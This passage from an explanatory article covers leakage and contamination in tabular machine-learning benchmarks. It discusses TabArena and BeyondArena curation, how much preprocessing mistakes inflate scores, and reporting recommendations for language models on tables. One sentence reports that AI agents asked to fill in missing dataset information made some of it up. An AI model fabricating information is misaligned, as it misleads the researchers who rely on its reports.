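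OpenML-CC18 excludes time series, so it would still reject the Bitcoin table. The data-science salary table isn't a time series, and XGBoost scored 99.5% on it rather than 100%, so the rules against perfect prediction might not exclude it. Another rule bars datasets made by turning a regression problem into a yes/no question. To exclude the salary table, curators would have to extend that rule to cover values split into four ranges.

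### Leaks that curators found by reading

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 datasets from earlier academic benchmarks and found leakage in 11. Seven were among the 44 datasets collected by Grinsztajn and colleagues, and three were among the 36 in TabZilla. Both collections had been filtered semi-automatically, using properties such as dataset size and the scores of simple methods.

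One of the 11 clearly has leaking features. The task is to predict how long a graphics processor takes to multiply two matrices. The data contain four target variables, and the benchmark version includes three of them as features. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, no column other than these three had any importance. The four values are presumably repeat timings of the same calculation, so they would be close but not identical, and a rule against perfect prediction would miss the leak.

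In other datasets, the leak comes from how researchers divide the rows. If the task is to predict demand for hire bikes from the weather and the time, a random split means a model can learn from rows recorded shortly before and after the one it has to predict. A dataset of Facebook posts includes the same posts at several points in time, so a random split puts versions of one post in both training and test data. Checking columns one at a time would not detect either leak.

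*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier studies and kept 51. Two of the researchers reviewed the datasets by hand using ten criteria.

| A dataset must | This excludes, for example |
|---|---|
| be unique in the benchmark | the same table under another name or with another target |
| suit a random split | forecasts and repeated records of the same people |
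| come from a tabular problem | images converted to columns |
| come from a real random process | values calculated from a formula |
| have a real predictive purpose and not be trivial | surveys that nobody meant to use for prediction |
| have 500 to 250,000 training rows | very small teaching datasets |
| be free of irreversible faults | preprocessing that leaks the target |
| have a suitable licence | many Kaggle competition datasets |
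| allow automatic download | tables that require a user account |
| raise no obvious ethical concern | the Boston housing data |

When screening datasets for numeric leakage, it matters whether the leakage can be reversed. If someone has combined all the columns using the whole table, including the test rows, nobody can undo the leakage without the original data. A spare copy of the target is easy to delete, so it needn't disqualify a dataset. Erickson and colleagues generally looked for and used the original version of a table.

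They counted a dataset as trivial if at least one model was consistently perfect or several models tied for the highest score. None of the datasets that met the other criteria was trivial by this definition. They stopped investigating a dataset once they found a clear reason to exclude it, so their totals don't show how many of the 1,053 had leaks.

Only 9 of the 72 OpenML-CC18 datasets met the criteria. The requirement for a random split excluded 68 of the 119 datasets that met every other criterion. It would also exclude a table for forecasting share prices, even if none of its columns leaked the answer.

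### What BeyondArena changed

The TabArena team's next benchmark, BeyondArena, brings back tables that need non-random splits. *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper that introduced it, reports that the curators kept 142 of 1,128 datasets. (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", the assumption that usually justifies a random split.) They accepted tables that must be split by date or group, such as hospital, and tables with as few as 100 training rows.

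They also relaxed the definition of a trivial dataset. A dataset now counts as trivial only if every model, without tuning, gets the same better-than-random score or makes no errors. This rule removed one TabArena dataset, anneal, on which all the models were perfect. It would probably not remove the Bitcoin table, since a decision tree is likely to make a few mistakes there.

A manual check offers better protection. For every task with a split by date, the curators verified that each feature would have been available when the prediction was made. However, the Open column would pass this check in a morning forecast of a closing price, even though it would nearly reveal the answer.

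BeyondArena excludes ordinary time-series forecasting. *Beyond IID* explains that testing such data as if each prediction were made at the moment of the outcome would often make the task meaningless, because "one could just read off the target variable", such as a share price. The curators also dropped uninformative row identifiers and shuffled tables that weren't split by date. Dropping the identifiers would remove the row numbers from the labour-force table, but not hours worked.

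This work was hard to automate. When the curators asked AI agents to find missing information about datasets, the agents made some of it up. Duplicates were also hard to spot, and the curators suspect that Kaggle's rewards for original contributions encourage people to disguise them. The curators removed the much-copied Pima diabetes data for ethical reasons.

Neither benchmark can directly replace UniPredict as a test of few-shot prompts. TabArena requires at least 500 training rows, and BeyondArena excludes tasks with fewer than 100 because tasks that small need different testing methods. Researchers could still take four examples from a BeyondArena table, but they would have to check for contamination themselves.

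### How much five mistakes add to a score

Even a well-chosen dataset can give an inflated score if researchers let information from the test rows into training. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) tested five ways this can happen, using eight yes/no datasets, three conventional methods and five random splits. Each combination had a clean run and a leaking run for every type of leak, which makes 600 pairs.

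The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that the model gives a random row whose answer is "yes" a higher score than a random row whose answer is "no", with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A point in the table below is 0.01.

| Mistake | What the leaking run did | Mean change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding | replaced each category with its average answer, including test answers | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
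| Feature selection | used test answers when choosing the most informative columns | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Duplicated rows | added copies of 20% of the test rows to the training data | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling | used test rows when putting columns on a common scale | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Imputation | used test rows when filling gaps with a column's median | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

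Mistakes that exposed test answers raised scores, while those that used only the test rows' features made almost no difference. The intervals for the three mistakes that raised scores most overlap widely, so their order could easily change with other datasets. The order also depends on the method, since duplicated rows added 2.55 points for random forests but only 0.65 for logistic regression.

To test target encoding, Sharma added a column of random categories, so any gain had to come from the leak. A test row's own answer makes up about half of its encoded value when its category has two rows, and about a fiftieth when it has 50. In a separate test with logistic regression, the gain fell from 5.87 points to 0.61 as the average category grew from two rows to 50.

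Sharma deliberately left out features that stand in for the label, so the experiment does not estimate numeric leakage. The 2.42 points are not an upper limit on it either, because Adj Close contains the whole answer and an encoded category contains only part of it. Splitting the data before any other processing prevents every mistake in the table except deliberately adding test rows to the training data, but it does not stop a column from revealing the label.

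### Seven recommendations for reporting

Gorla and Puduppully end their study with seven recommendations, each aimed at a particular error. They also consider which ones researchers could follow with a closed model, whose weights and training data are secret.

| Recommendation | Error it would catch | Usable with closed models, according to Gorla and Puduppully |
|---|---|---|
| Report the majority-class baseline, the base model's score and Cohen's kappa | treating 94.9% on the stroke table as skill | yes |
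| Report each type of task separately | letting quartile tasks hide weak results on yes/no tasks | yes |
| Release the test code, raw predictions and baselines | overlooking numeric leakage in how a task was built | no |
| Look for contamination beyond identical rows | missing the labour-force copy because its columns have other names | partly |
| Check that a task needs several features | counting weekdays and course titles as reasoning about tables | yes |
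| Compare with an instruction-trained model that has seen no tables | crediting table training with a general ability to follow instructions | yes |
| Have reviewers and users question the evidence | accepting near-perfect scores without any of these checks | yes |

Some of these verdicts are too generous and one is too strict. The first recommendation includes reporting the base model's score, which may be unavailable for a commercial system. Checking whether a task needs several features involves searching the training data for facts such as dates paired with weekdays, which is impossible when the data are secret. Gorla and Puduppully class the recommendation to release code, predictions and baselines as inapplicable to closed models, but an outside researcher who tests such a model can release all three. They even suggest that outside evaluators publish their code.

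To estimate contamination in closed models, they propose altered datasets, data from after the training cutoff, and prompts that ask for memorized rows. They write that each gives an upper bound on contamination, but the prompts do not, because they can miss rows the model remembers only approximately.

None of the seven recommendations explicitly includes a one-column baseline. Releasing code and predictions would let other people calculate one if they thought to do so.

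To see whether the problems extended beyond Tabula-8B, Gorla and Puduppully examined five other papers. One is a survey of language models for tables. The others introduced UniPredict, GTL, CARTE and TabLLM, which turns rows into prompts for few-shot classification. None of the five reported a majority-class baseline, a chance-corrected measure such as kappa or an analysis of contamination, and none released raw predictions. The UniPredict paper, for example, reported a 2.2% gain in accuracy over XGBoost without showing the accuracy of always predicting the most common class.

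The finding is less damaging for some of these papers than for others. TabLLM's main measure is AUC, on which a constant answer scores 0.5 however imbalanced the classes are, so readers already know the score for no skill. CARTE isn't strictly a language model, as Gorla and Puduppully acknowledge, and 40 of its 51 test datasets have numeric targets, which have no majority class. CARTE also reports results over ten random splits with standard deviations. Five papers chosen for their influence are too few to show how common these omissions are in the field.

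### Removing easy tasks or keeping them

Gorla and Puduppully recommend excluding tasks that need only one feature. This makes a high average better evidence that a model reasons over several features. Calculated from their scores for individual datasets, Tabula-8B's mean lift falls from 14.6 points to about 10.5 without the 11 price tables. It falls to about 8.5 without the tables on salaries, women's employment, online courses, workouts and Pokémon types as well.

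They also say that benchmark designers should generally leave out data from widely copied sources, such as share prices and Kaggle competitions, and assume contamination unless there is evidence against it. Extending that exclusion to everything on Kaggle would eliminate UniPredict entirely.

The argument against excluding tables with redundant columns is that real tables often have them. A company may well store salaries in two currencies and want a model to fill in missing values. A benchmark without such tables would be a poor test of this task. Kohli, Feurer and colleagues warn more generally that unrepresentative tasks can lead to misleading conclusions about which methods work.

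The choice of datasets can also change which methods score best. In *Beyond IID*, pretrained models such as TabPFN led on small tables and tables split at random, but fell behind conventional methods on large tables and tables split by group. A collection limited to small, randomly split tables would not have revealed this weakness.

Strict selection also leaves fewer datasets to learn from. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, looked for properties of the 51 TabArena datasets that would explain which kind of model does best. They started with hundreds of properties, and only two associations survived their statistical checks. They could not tell whether the datasets were too varied for such patterns or too few to reveal them.

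The alternative is to keep an easy task and report the best one-column rule beside the model's score:

margin = accuracy − accuracy of the best one-column rule

| Table | Majority-class baseline (%) | Best one-column rule (%) | Tabula-8B (%) | Lift (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin closing price | 26.3 | 100 | 99.1 | 72.8 | −0.9 |
| US women's labour force | 56.8 | 100 | 99.6 | 42.8 | −0.4 |

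The one-column figures assume that Adj Close always equals Close and that every woman with paid hours counts as in the labour force. The lifts look like two of Tabula-8B's biggest successes, but the margins show that it did no better than a rule that reads one number.

Reporting the margin is better than excluding the table because it doesn't need a cutoff. A rule that excludes only tables with perfect prediction treats a table where one column scores 99.9% the same as a table where no column helps, but a reader who sees the 99.9% can decide how to interpret the model's score. Reporting the margin also keeps the table available to people who want to test how well models fill in spreadsheets.

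Researchers should choose the baseline's column using training rows, because the best of 20 columns on the test rows may have scored highest by luck. They should also report how much data the baseline used, since a rule fitted to thousands of rows has an advantage over a model that saw four. On price tables the comparison is fair, because matching a price to one of the printed ranges needs no training rows.

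Averaging margins over a whole benchmark would be misleading because no model can have a positive margin on a table where one column scores 100%, however well the model combines features. Normalised lift is undefined on these tables because it divides by the gap between that column's score and 100%, which is zero. It makes more sense to report these tables as a separate group.

A simple rule would also miss the course titles and workout dates, so researchers would still have to test the language model on those tables one column at a time.

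Researchers have to decide what the prediction is for before they can tell whether a column that scores high on its own is a legitimate input. For a morning forecast of Bitcoin's closing price, they should delete the columns whose values aren't known by then, and report the model's accuracy next to the accuracy of using the opening price as the prediction.
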